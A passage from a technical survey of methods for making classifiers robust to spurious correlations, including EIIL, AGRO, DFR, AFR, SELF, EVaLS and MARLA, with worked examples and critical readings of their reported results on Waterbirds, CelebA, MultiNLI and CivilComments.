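With ARL, AUROC for the worst group rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on census income data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school data, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on data about reoffending. A form of DRO without the restriction scored 0.869, 0.683 and 0.616 on the same three datasets. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that noisy labels explain the poor result on reoffending. When they flipped labels at random in the income data, ARL got worse there too. The adversary also gave high weights to all the high earners, who make up 23% of the income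 data, even those the classifier already got right. Part of the gain may therefore come from ordinary class balancing.

ARL produces weights and no groups, so there is nothing for a person to inspect or for Group DRO to train on.

### EIIL: the split that most violates invariance

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, search for whole groups instead. Their method, EIIL, comes from work on invariant learning, where groups are called environments. An invariant learner looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. For a representation $\Phi(x)$ and two environments, the requirement is

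$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h$$

A representation that records only whether the background is water fails the invariance requirement if 95% of images with water backgrounds show waterbirds in one environment but only 20% do in the other. Invariant learning then discourages the model from using the background.

Invariant learning normally relies on people to supply the environments. EIIL instead takes a reference model that presumably relies on the spurious attribute, holds it fixed, and finds the split of the training data on which this model most violates the invariance requirement. It measures the violation with the penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM multiplies the model's output by a factor $w$, which stays at 1, and penalises the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to $w$. A large gradient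 means that making the model more or less confident would reduce the loss in that environment.

Each example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and EIIL maximises

$$\sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \left\| \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\| \quad \text{at } w = 1$$

where $\tilde\Phi$ is the reference model. The whole procedure has four steps:

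1. Train the reference model by ERM and freeze it.
2. Start from random probabilities and adjust them by gradient ascent, for 10,000 steps on coloured digits and 20,000 on Waterbirds.
3. Draw each example's environment from its probabilities.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, using IRM or Group DRO.

### Coloured digits, step by step

The two-class version of Colored MNIST shows what the search finds. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the digit's shape matches the resulting label in 75% of the images. Colour matches that label in 85% of the training images, which makes it the better predictor in training, but in only 10% of the test images.

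Colour and shape match the label independently of each other, which gives four kinds of training image.

| | Shape matches the label | Shape does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the label | 63.75% | 21.25% |
| Colour does not match | 11.25% | 3.75% |

Suppose the reference model uses only colour and assigns a probability of 0.85 to the class that the colour indicates. The next table compares three ways to split the training images. The last column is the EIIL objective for this model.

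| Split | Colour matches the label in each part | Shape matches the label in each part | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two environments supplied with the dataset | 90% and 80% | 75% and 75% | 0.09 |
| Whether colour matches the label | 100% and 0% | 75% and 75% | 0.44 |
| Class label | 85% and 85% | 75% and 75% | 0 |

The second split scores about five times as high as the supplied environments and gives the next model much clearer evidence against colour. A rule based on colour is always right in one part and always wrong in the other, so it's useless to a learner that has to do well in both. A rule based on shape is right 75% of the time in each. In the supplied environments, the colour rule is right more often than the shape rule in both parts.

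The invariance requirement alone would not single out this split, because splitting by class also violates it as much as possible. If each environment holds all the images of one class, images of the same colour always have one label in the first environment and the other label in the second. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that several splits can be optimal. In this example, the gradient objective does distinguish the two splits, because the two colours' contributions to the gradient cancel out in the split by class.

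For two classes, the objective as written also has a simple solution. Let $m$ be the reference model's margin on an example, positive when the prediction is right. With the logistic loss, the example's contribution to the gradient is

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

which is negative for every correct prediction and positive for every mistake. The two sums are therefore largest in size when one environment contains all the mistakes and the other contains everything else. In other words, the ideal result of the search is the error set that JTT records directly. Creager and colleagues note the same link for a simplified version of their method. The remaining difference is in the retraining, since JTT upweights the mistakes by a fixed factor and EIIL passes both parts to IRM or Group DRO.

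### How much EIIL gains

On the coloured digits, EIIL with IRM reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 13.8% for ERM and 65.5% for IRM with the supplied environments. The flipped labels limit the expected accuracy of any classifier to 75%, so EIIL achieved most of the possible gain over ERM. Its advantage over the supplied environments is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, which was 2.7 points for EIIL and 2.3 for IRM.

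Such small advantages can easily arise by chance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that several correction methods, including Group DRO, sometimes did better with inferred group labels than with true ones. The study attributes these fluctuations to validation sets with only two examples per minority group. The inferred labels came from SpRAy, a tool that clusters explanations of a model's predictions, and for some datasets they were too poor to use.

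Creager and colleagues compared EIIL with ARL on an altered version of the census income data. In training, 94% of men and 6% of women had the high-income label, and the test data reversed the pattern. Test accuracy was 31.1% for ERM, 61.3% for ARL and 78.8% for EIIL. The ranking makes sense because reweighting hard examples only weakens the link between sex and income, while invariant learning is designed to find predictors that don't depend on it. The absolute figures are optimistic because the settings for each method were chosen from 20 evaluations on the test data.

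The other two experiments used Group DRO for the retraining.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, EIIL | Worst group, Group DRO with known groups | Average, ERM | Average, EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% | 92.0% | 90.5% |

On Waterbirds, the search put most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same environment. The reference model had trained for a single pass through the data, and longer training gave worse results. JTT has the same problem with when to stop training, and we would expect it here if the search recovers the reference model's mistakes. Together, the reference model and the search added just over a minute to a run of 4.7 hours.

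The CivilComments result has much less to do with adversaries. The gradient search was slow on so many comments, so Creager and colleagues split them by whether the reference model classified them correctly. They chose the reference model that gave the best final worst-group accuracy on validation data, which was a constant classifier that gives every comment the same label. This classifier is wrong on every comment of one class and right on the rest, so EIIL on this dataset is Group DRO with the class labels as groups, and its gain of 5.4 points comes from balancing the classes.

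### When the reference model learns the right feature

EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of flipped labels in the coloured digits while colour still matched the label 85% of the time. When few enough labels are flipped, shape predicts the label better than colour does, and ERM learns shape instead.

| Share of flipped labels | Shape matches the label | Result |
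|---|---|---|
| above 20% | below 80% | EIIL does as well as IRM with the supplied environments, or better |
| 10% to 20% | 80% to 90% | EIIL does worse than IRM but better than ERM |
| below 10% | above 90% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

The method fails by the same mechanism that made it succeed earlier, but with shape and colour swapped. Suppose 5% of the labels are flipped, so shape matches 95% of them and the reference model uses shape. Its mistakes are the images with flipped labels. Splitting them off makes shape always right in one part and always wrong in the other, while colour matches 85% of the labels in both. Colour now looks like the invariant feature, so the new model learns to rely on it, even though colour is wrong in 90% of the test images.

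When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM reference model with a hand-coded rule that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the weak point is the reference model, not the search. But a practitioner who could write that rule would already know the spurious attribute. As a partial solution, the researchers suggest a validation set with the kind of shift expected in use, which could help to choose a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply between the training and validation data. This still requires someone to know what sort of shift to expect.

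In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) acknowledges that the method replaces one assumption with another. It no longer requires people to supply environments, but it does require the reference model to fail under the shift that matters. XRM relies on much the same assumption. In Waterbirds, the assumption needs to hold only roughly, because ERM uses both the bird and the background.

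### AGRO: a task model against a grouper

EIIL learns one number for each training example, so it has no way to assign groups to new examples, and its experiments use only two environments. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, instead train a small network, the grouper, that assigns examples to any number of groups. Its memberships are soft. Example $i$ belongs to group $g$ with probability $P_{ig}$, so a comment that mentions two identities can belong partly to two groups. The average loss of a group is

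$$L_g(\theta,\phi) = \frac{\sum_i P_{ig}(\phi)\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i P_{ig}(\phi)}$$

and the task model and the grouper play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta,\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_g \le \frac{p_g}{\alpha}, \;\; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of the data in group $g$. For fixed groups, this is the greedy variant of Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst $\alpha$ share of the data.

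Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the first and third form one group and the second and fourth form the other, each group has an average loss of 0.5, and the objective is also 0.5. If the grouper puts the last two examples together, the objective rises to 0.85. The task model must then reduce its loss on those two examples to lower the objective.

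A grouper that could sort the examples in any way it liked would always collect the highest losses in one group, and the objective would become CVaR DRO with the same $\alpha$. What keeps AGRO from this is that the grouper has only two layers and must compute the memberships from general features of each example. These features are:

- the example's representation in a pretrained encoder, before any training on the task
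- its representation after training on the task
- its label
- the class probabilities that an ERM model predicts for it

The last item comes from cross-validation. Paranjape and colleagues divide the training data into several parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. As in XRM, this prevents a model from predicting an example correctly only because it memorised it.

The grouper also needs a good starting point, because from a random one it tends to put every example in the same group. The worst group is then the whole dataset, its loss is the average loss, and training the task model reduces to ERM. Paranjape and colleagues avoid this by first training the grouper to reproduce the clusters that Domino finds, which already differ in their error rates.

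The two networks train in alternating rounds, with one frozen while the other learns. In the task model's round, examples in the worst groups get a weight of $1/\alpha$ and the rest get 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used for three of the four main datasets, examples in the worst groups count 50 times as much as the others.

In the grouper's round, Paranjape and colleagues give the worst groups a weight of $\alpha$ and the others a weight of 1, and then maximise the weighted loss. Suppose an example with a loss of 2 belongs half to the worst group and half to another. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it contributes $2 \times (0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1) = 1.2$. Moving it fully into the worst group would lower this to 0.4, and moving it fully out would raise it to 2. Taken literally, the update pushes hard examples out of the worst group, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The algorithm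 re-sorts the groups by loss at every step, which may change the outcome, but Paranjape and colleagues don't discuss this.

### What AGRO gains on known groups

Paranjape and colleagues report accuracy on ten groups in the four standard datasets, using newer pretrained networks than most earlier work. The table shows seven of these groups. Each MultiNLI group contains the examples for which the named cue is misleading.

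| Group | ERM | JTT | GEORGE | "EIIL" baseline | AGRO | Group DRO with one known cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, negation | 75.8% | 71.9% | 54.3% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| MultiNLI, word overlap | 45.5% | 48.2% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 90.2% | 83.5% | 96.2% | 78.8% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 97.4% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 84.6% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
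| CelebA, blond men | 39.6% | 75.8% | 57.7% | 55.5% | 69.2% | 86.8% |
| CivilComments, toxic, mentions Black people | 58.3% | 40.7% | 52.8% | 88.7% | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| CivilComments, toxic, mentions LGBTQ people | 53.1% | 43.6% | 64.2% | 78.4% | 66.2% | 83.8% |

The paper's headline gain over ERM, 25.5% on average, is a relative figure. In percentage points, the average gain over the ten groups is 13.4, and more than half of it comes from the three CelebA groups. Average accuracy falls only slightly, by at most 1.7 points on any of the four datasets. The claim that AGRO improves several groups in every dataset is not quite right, since accuracy on landbirds on water fell from 97.4% to 96.1%.

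The word-overlap row is a good argument for discovering groups. Group DRO had labels only for the negation cue, and its accuracy on the word-overlap group fell below ERM's, much as happened with the unlabelled cue in UrbanCars. AGRO raised accuracy on both the negation and word-overlap groups.

AGRO compares less well with other discovery methods. JTT is 6.6 points ahead on blond men, and the "EIIL" baseline beats AGRO by 12 to 18 points on all three CivilComments groups. On every dataset in the table except Waterbirds, Paranjape and colleagues used the class labels as groups instead of running EIIL's search, because the search is slow on large datasets. The baseline that beat AGRO on CivilComments therefore simply balanced the classes.

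The choice of CivilComments groups favours class balancing. All three contain only toxic comments, so any method that makes the model flag more comments will score well on them, even if the model also flags more harmless comments by mistake. Average accuracy was 88.0% with class labels as groups and 91.2% with AGRO. The standard measure for this dataset also covers the non-toxic groups and would have shown the trade-off better.

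Tuning also affects the comparison. Paranjape and colleagues chose the final models for all the discovery methods without group labels, whereas JTT's usual results depend on those labels. JTT scored 40.7% on one CivilComments group in their comparison, while its worst-group accuracy was 69.3% when Liu and colleagues tuned it. Testing every method without labels is fair in principle, and probably closer to practice. But according to the paper's appendix, Paranjape and colleagues tuned AGRO's $\alpha$ on known worst-group accuracy, so AGRO had some help from the labels.

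When the researchers used a known group to select every method's model, the other methods came closer to AGRO. On the MultiNLI negation group, ERM rose to 78.0% and the "EIIL" baseline to 77.5%, with AGRO still at 82.3%. On waterbirds on land, EIIL moved ahead, at 97.0% to AGRO's 96.2%. The scores for this group all fit a total of 133 images, which makes that difference one image. The standard validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, while the test set has 642. If the researchers evaluated on validation images, the same images helped to choose the models, and all the Waterbirds scores are probably somewhat too high.

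The paper also reports two different accuracies for ERM on the negation group, 75.8% in the main results and 84.8% in an appendix that compares pretrained networks. Both figures are for the same network and the same number of passes, though the appendix uses a slightly smaller batch. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the higher figure would put ERM ahead of AGRO and even Group DRO.

Older encoders leave more room for improvement on Waterbirds. With a weaker image encoder, accuracy on waterbirds on land was 52.6% for ERM, 78.9% for AGRO and 81.0% for a group-robust baseline with known groups. Switching to the better encoder alone raised ERM's accuracy by 37.6 points, more than AGRO added with either encoder.

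### Which parts of AGRO matter

Paranjape and colleagues measured the effect of each component by adding them one at a time and training on the resulting groups.

| Groups from | MultiNLI, negation | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 74.0% | 90.2% |
| Clusters of representations | 74.1% | 63.9% |
| Domino's clusters, which also use labels and predictions | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| AGRO's grouper, without pretrained features | 79.2% | 94.7% |
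| AGRO's grouper, with pretrained features | 80.6% | 96.2% |

The 6.6-point gain on MultiNLI comes about equally from the information about errors and the adversarial training, with a little more from the pretrained features. On Waterbirds, both kinds of clustering did worse than ERM, but the grouper did better. This is the best evidence that training a grouper improves on clustering, although it rests on the small set of 133 images.

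The most important settings are the number of groups and $\alpha$. AGRO behaves like ERM with few groups or a large $\alpha$, but with many groups or a small $\alpha$, the examples it weights heavily may be noise. When the researchers used 500 groups on CelebA, one of the groups with the most errors showed a celebrity with ginger hair whom the dataset labels as blond, though the model had correctly predicted "not blond". Upweighting that group would have trained the model to repeat the labelling error.

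### Data from other sources

If AGRO stops models from relying on accidental patterns in one dataset, those models should also do better on data that other people collected for the same task. Paranjape and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with mixed results and small gains.

For MultiNLI, AGRO's reported average improvement over ERM across seven other test sets is 3.0% in relative terms, or 1.2 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of the relative gain comes from one deliberately difficult test set, on which accuracy rose from 30.2% to 34.9%. Guessing among three classes would give about 33%. On HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 73.1%, despite AGRO's gain on the word-overlap group within MultiNLI.

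On sentiment in film reviews, accuracy rose by 4.7 points on one outside test set and fell by 3.4 on another, and most of the other changes were below one point. On paraphrase detection, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 41.8% for sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning. The class-label baseline reached 43.7% on the same pairs, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by more than eight points. On object recognition in photographs, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on an outside collection.

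The other discovery methods often did worse than ERM on outside data. GEORGE lost an average of 4.7% in relative terms on the MultiNLI tests. AGRO at least seems to do little harm when nobody knows which correlations a dataset contains, which is useful for a method meant for new tasks.

### Whether people recognise AGRO's groups

If a grouper finds real spurious cues, people should be able to see a feature that the examples in each group share. Paranjape and colleagues tested this with ten graduate students and 15 groups, five each from MultiNLI, film reviews and CelebA. The students saw a few examples from a group and then chose which of two new examples belonged to it. They were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

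This evidence is modest. Three students judged each group and mostly agreed with one another, so their 45 answers carry little more information than 15 independent ones would. The students also saw the model's prediction for every example. Examples in this kind of group tend to share a prediction, so a student could sometimes have picked the right example from the prediction alone. Finally, the researchers had AGRO make many smaller groups for the study, with fewer than 100 examples each, and picked those with the most errors, so the students did not judge the groups used in training.

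The students also edited text examples in ways they thought would change the model's prediction. Several of their edits point to plausible cues. In one MultiNLI group, the second sentence contained words like "all", "only" or "solely", and the correct label was "neutral". In another, the two sentences contained opposites, such as "behind" and "in front", which went with the label "contradiction". The CelebA groups suggested a link between hats, sunglasses or short hair and the label "not blond". But nobody checked during the study whether the edits changed the predictions. Johnson and colleagues found with slices from clustering that a convincing description can be wrong about why a model fails.

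### Joint or sequential discovery

Paranjape and colleagues present AGRO as a method that learns the groups and the task together, in contrast to earlier work that finds the groups first. Their appendix describes something closer to a sequence. They use a single round, because further rounds brought no gain and the features would have to be recomputed each time. In practice, the procedure is as follows:

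1. Train the task model for three passes with random groups, which amounts to a weak ERM model.
2. Compute the features and train the grouper to match Domino's clusters.
3. Train the grouper against the frozen task model for one to five passes.
4. Train the task model on the resulting groups for 10 to 20 passes.

Like EIIL, this procedure trains a reference model, then searches for groups, and then does robust training. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between training the groups and training the final model, and found no benefit. They also see a conceptual difficulty with alternating, because the final model should be invariant across all the environments found during training, not only the latest ones.

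Faster alternation seems to be worse. When Paranjape and colleagues switched between the two networks after every batch, worst-group accuracy was lower than with long, separate rounds. This agrees with the JTT experiment in which frequent updates of the error set reduced accuracy. ARL updates its adversary throughout training, but Lahoti and colleagues don't compare it with a version that fixes the weights, so its gains provide little evidence about whether alternation helps.

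One can instead repeat the whole sequence a few times, so that each model trains on stable groups. Creager recalls that his early attempt to repeat EIIL was unstable. He says that Mishra and Liu later repeated the search with a different theoretical justification and did improve the final model. He compares their procedure to boosting, which trains a series of models, each on the examples that the previous ones got wrong.

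## Retraining on discovered groups and choosing the final model

Just Train Twice (JTT), XRM and AGRO all train a full network on the groups they find, so they need at least one more training run. Another approach uses less compute by keeping the first network and replacing only its last layer.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a neural classifier scores each class by taking a weighted sum of an example's features, the numbers that make up its representation. The earlier layers, called the feature extractor, compute these features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ERM's failures come mainly from the last layer. Suppose one feature is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the last layer gives the bird feature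 a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network misclassifies it as a landbird. Reducing the background weight to 0.1 raises the score to 0.9, which corrects the mistake without changing the features.

A ResNet-50 trained with ERM on Waterbirds was tested on the same birds against plain grey to check whether ERM learns to recognise the birds at all. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey. Another network, trained without any birds on misleading backgrounds, scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey images.

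These networks started from pretrained weights, so much of their ability to recognise birds may have come from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on composite images, with an easy handwritten digit at the top and a harder picture below that determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier could still identify the harder picture from the networks' features with close to the best possible accuracy. The classifier failed when the digit always agreed with the label and the harder pictures were photographs of cars and trucks.

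Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM in the usual way.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels, keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many from each of the others.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

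The only setting to tune is the penalty strength. On Waterbirds, a balanced subset of the validation set has 4 × 133 = 532 images, far fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so the fit needs the penalty.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
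| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR is within 1.5 points of Group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it is 3 points behind. It needs far fewer group labels, but it trains on more data because it includes the validation set, which Group DRO uses only to choose settings. On Waterbirds, this adds 133 waterbirds on land to the 56 in the training set.

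Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on the original training images worked significantly worse than refitting it on held-out data. Presumably the network already fits the training images, including the rare ones it has memorised, so a new last layer has few mistakes to correct.

A new last layer can also use only the information already in the features, in its existing form. Image networks tend to judge an object by its texture rather than its shape. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with the texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst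 group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Automatic feature reweighting

DFR needs group labels to build its balanced set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace them with the first network's own predictions. Their method, AFR, trains the network on 80% of the training set and refits the last layer on the other 20%, giving each example the weight

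$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability the first network gives to the correct label, $\beta_{y}$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly mistakes count. A second penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an image with $\hat p_i = 0.05$ counts about 52 times as much as one of the same class with $\hat p_i = 0.95$. At this value, each of the four Waterbirds groups had between 15% and 31% of the total weight.

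AFR trains its first network to convergence, so unlike JTT, it has no stopping time to choose for that network. It can do this because, like XRM, it identifies mistakes only on examples the network was not trained on.

| Worst-group accuracy (average) | ERM | JTT | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 90.4% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 82.0% (91.3%) |
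| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 73.4% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 68.7% (89.8%) |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% (95.3%) | 52.3% (64.2%) | 56.0% (70.1%) |

The Waterbirds result is impressive, since a fifth of the training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land. The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in images from two collections, and the spurious cue is which collection an image came from. AFR greatly improves worst-group accuracy on this task, but it lowers average accuracy by 25 points and leaves the worst group only a little above chance.

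On CelebA, AFR scores six points below DFR, which Qiu and colleagues trace to the weights. AFR gives the same weight to a blond woman and a blond man with the same predicted probability, and blond women outnumber blond men by more than 16 to 1. ERM misclassifies about 11% of the women and 53% of the men. At CelebA's training proportions, that is about 2,490 women and 730 men, so even putting all the weight on the mistakes would favour the women by more than three to one. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find the best weights from the predictions and labels alone, and it could not balance the groups. With balanced weights, the same refit reached 86%. JTT has the same limit, since its error set also depends only on predictions and labels.

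### Class balance and a held-out split

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) refitted the last layer on held-out data in three ways to measure how much of DFR's gain comes from balancing the groups and how much from balancing the classes. Their version of CivilComments has four groups instead of sixteen, so their results on it are not comparable with those above.

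| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Refit on held-out data as they are | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Refit with balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Refit with balanced groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On CivilComments, balancing the classes works nearly as well as balancing the groups, much as it did for JTT and EIIL. On CelebA and MultiNLI, it works much less well than balancing the groups.

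The Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, divides each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so balancing its classes also balances its groups. Even a refit with no balancing reaches 88.0%, so the Waterbirds result should not be counted as another success for class balance. The validation set's creators used group information to build it, and a method that trains on it benefits from that information even without group labels.

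A fairer test takes the held-out data from the training set. LaBonte and colleagues trained the network on 95% of the training data and refitted the last layer on the remaining 5%, balancing the classes both times. They tuned nothing, so they needed no group labels even for model selection. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but lowered it on MultiNLI, compared with class-balanced ERM on all the training data. They suggest that accuracy fell on MultiNLI because the network there still benefits from every additional training example. They have no explanation for the gains, which are surprising because both parts of the data are equally imbalanced.

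The held-out data doesn't have to be fully balanced either. LaBonte and colleagues started from a balanced set and replaced most of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, they went from 92 blond men and 92 blond women to 23 men and 161 women. Keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples still gave 67% of the full gain over ERM, averaged over the four datasets. This is encouraging for discovered groups, which usually include some examples from other groups.

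### SELF: retraining on disagreements

LaBonte and colleagues also propose selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which adjusts the last layer on a small set of held-out examples instead of refitting it on all of them. Its best version picks the examples on which the final network and an early-stopped copy disagree most. For example, a photo of a waterbird on land is a candidate if the early copy gives it a 10% probability of being a waterbird and the final network gives it 70%. The method would pass over a landbird on land if both networks gave it a 99% probability of being a landbird. SELF needs class labels only for the examples it picks, in some cases as few as 20.

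Choosing examples by disagreement can work even when the early network is the less biased one. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy falls as training goes on, so the early network's mistakes are a poor guide. SELF scored 65.8% when it picked those mistakes and 79.1% when it picked disagreements.

| Examples used to adjust the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
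| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Misclassified by the final network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Disagreement with the early network | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The random baseline does surprisingly well, coming within four points of disagreement-based selection on both image datasets and beating it on CivilComments, although its CelebA score varied by 6.4 points between runs. It also beats the class-balanced refit on CelebA by 6.5 points, despite using fewer examples. This may be because LaBonte and colleagues tuned SELF, including its random version, on a group-labelled validation set but did not tune the class-balanced refit. The results clearly support choosing the examples carefully only on MultiNLI.

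### EVaLS: both ends of the loss

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, balance the data by combining high-loss and low-loss examples. Their method, EVaLS, sorts the held-out examples of each class by the first network's loss, then trains the last layer on the $k$ highest and the $k$ lowest. If 80% of the high-loss waterbirds and 2% of the low-loss ones were on land, 41% of the selected waterbirds would be on land, which is close to balanced.

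EVaLS comes with a proof that some choice of cut-offs at the two ends of a class's range of outputs balances the groups exactly if the network's outputs for the minority and majority each follow a normal distribution and the minority's is wider. If the majority's is wider, the two means must also be far enough apart. The proof doesn't give the cut-offs, and EVaLS simplifies by taking the same number of examples, $k$, from each end, so $k$ has to be chosen by validation.

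Using group labels only for model selection, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% on Waterbirds, 84.6% on CelebA and 75.1% on MultiNLI. The CelebA and MultiNLI results are better than AFR's 82.0% and 73.4%. The Waterbirds result is weak evidence for the method, because Ghaznavi and colleagues train the last layer on part of the validation set. It is only 1.4 points above LaBonte and colleagues' refit, which uses no balancing.

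### MARLA: correcting a few directions

Refitting a whole last layer on a few hundred heavily weighted examples can disturb weights that were fine. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, limit the damage by allowing changes only along a few directions in feature space. Their method, MARLA, has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on 80% of the training set.
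2. Weight the other examples by $e^{\gamma(1-\hat p_i)}$, which is AFR's weighting without the class term.
3. Find the $k$ directions along which the weighted features vary most, and collect them in a matrix $V_k$.
4. Learn a small matrix $A$ and add a correction to the network's original class scores $f(x)$:

$$f_{\text{MARLA}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top e(x)$$

where $e(x)$ is the list of features. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, ordinary last-layer weights number 2 × 2,048 = 4,096, while a correction along ten directions has 20. Because $A$ starts at zero, training begins from the exact predictions of ERM.

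When its model was selected without group labels, MARLA had a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds and 75.3% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. A version that could change the entire last layer scored 82.0% and 56.4%. In a synthetic test where the minority groups needed $K$ separate directions, worst-group accuracy recovered only once $k$ reached $K$, and directions taken from the unweighted features never helped. Like AFR, the method relies on the network's probabilities, so mislabelled examples can skew it, and it can't add a feature that the network never learned.

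### Prototype ensembles and soft memberships

A single linear boundary may suit one part of a class but not another. Diverse Prototypical Ensembles (To and colleagues, 2025) replace the last layer with several prototypes per class, so that different groups within a class, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, can each have a prototype close to them. Gourabathina and colleagues list the method's worst-group accuracy without group labels as 91.0% on Waterbirds, 81.9% on CelebA, 69.9% on CivilComments and 69.3% on MultiNLI. All four figures are within two points of MARLA's, but the method's average accuracy is lower than MARLA's by 5.4 points on CelebA and 9.2 points on CivilComments.

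Another way to avoid a hard division is to train with probabilistic memberships. If example $i$ belongs to group $g$ with probability $P_{ig}$ and the group has weight $q_g$, the example's weight in training is

$$\sum_g \frac{q_g P_{ig}}{\sum_j P_{jg}}$$

Suppose two groups have equal total weight and expected sizes of 100 and 900. An example that certainly belongs to the small group gets a weight of 0.005, and one that certainly belongs to the large group gets 0.00056. An example equally likely to belong to either gets 0.0028. If it had to be assigned to a single group, its weight would be nine times as large in the small group as in the large one. But if every example is split evenly between the groups, all the weights are equal and training reduces to ERM.

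We have little direct evidence that soft memberships help. In their experiments, EIIL and GEORGE both retrain with each example assigned to a single group. AGRO trains with soft memberships, but it makes so many other changes that the effect of the soft memberships is unclear.

### What each method needs

| Method | Data for the second stage | Group labels in retraining | Group labels in selection |
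|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | the training set, with errors repeated | no | yes |
| DFR | validation set | yes | yes |
| AFR | 20% of the training set | no | yes |
| Class-balanced refit | validation set, or 5% of the training set | no | no |
| SELF | a few selected held-out examples | no | yes |
| EVaLS | part of the validation set | no | optional |
| MARLA | 20% of the training set | no | optional |

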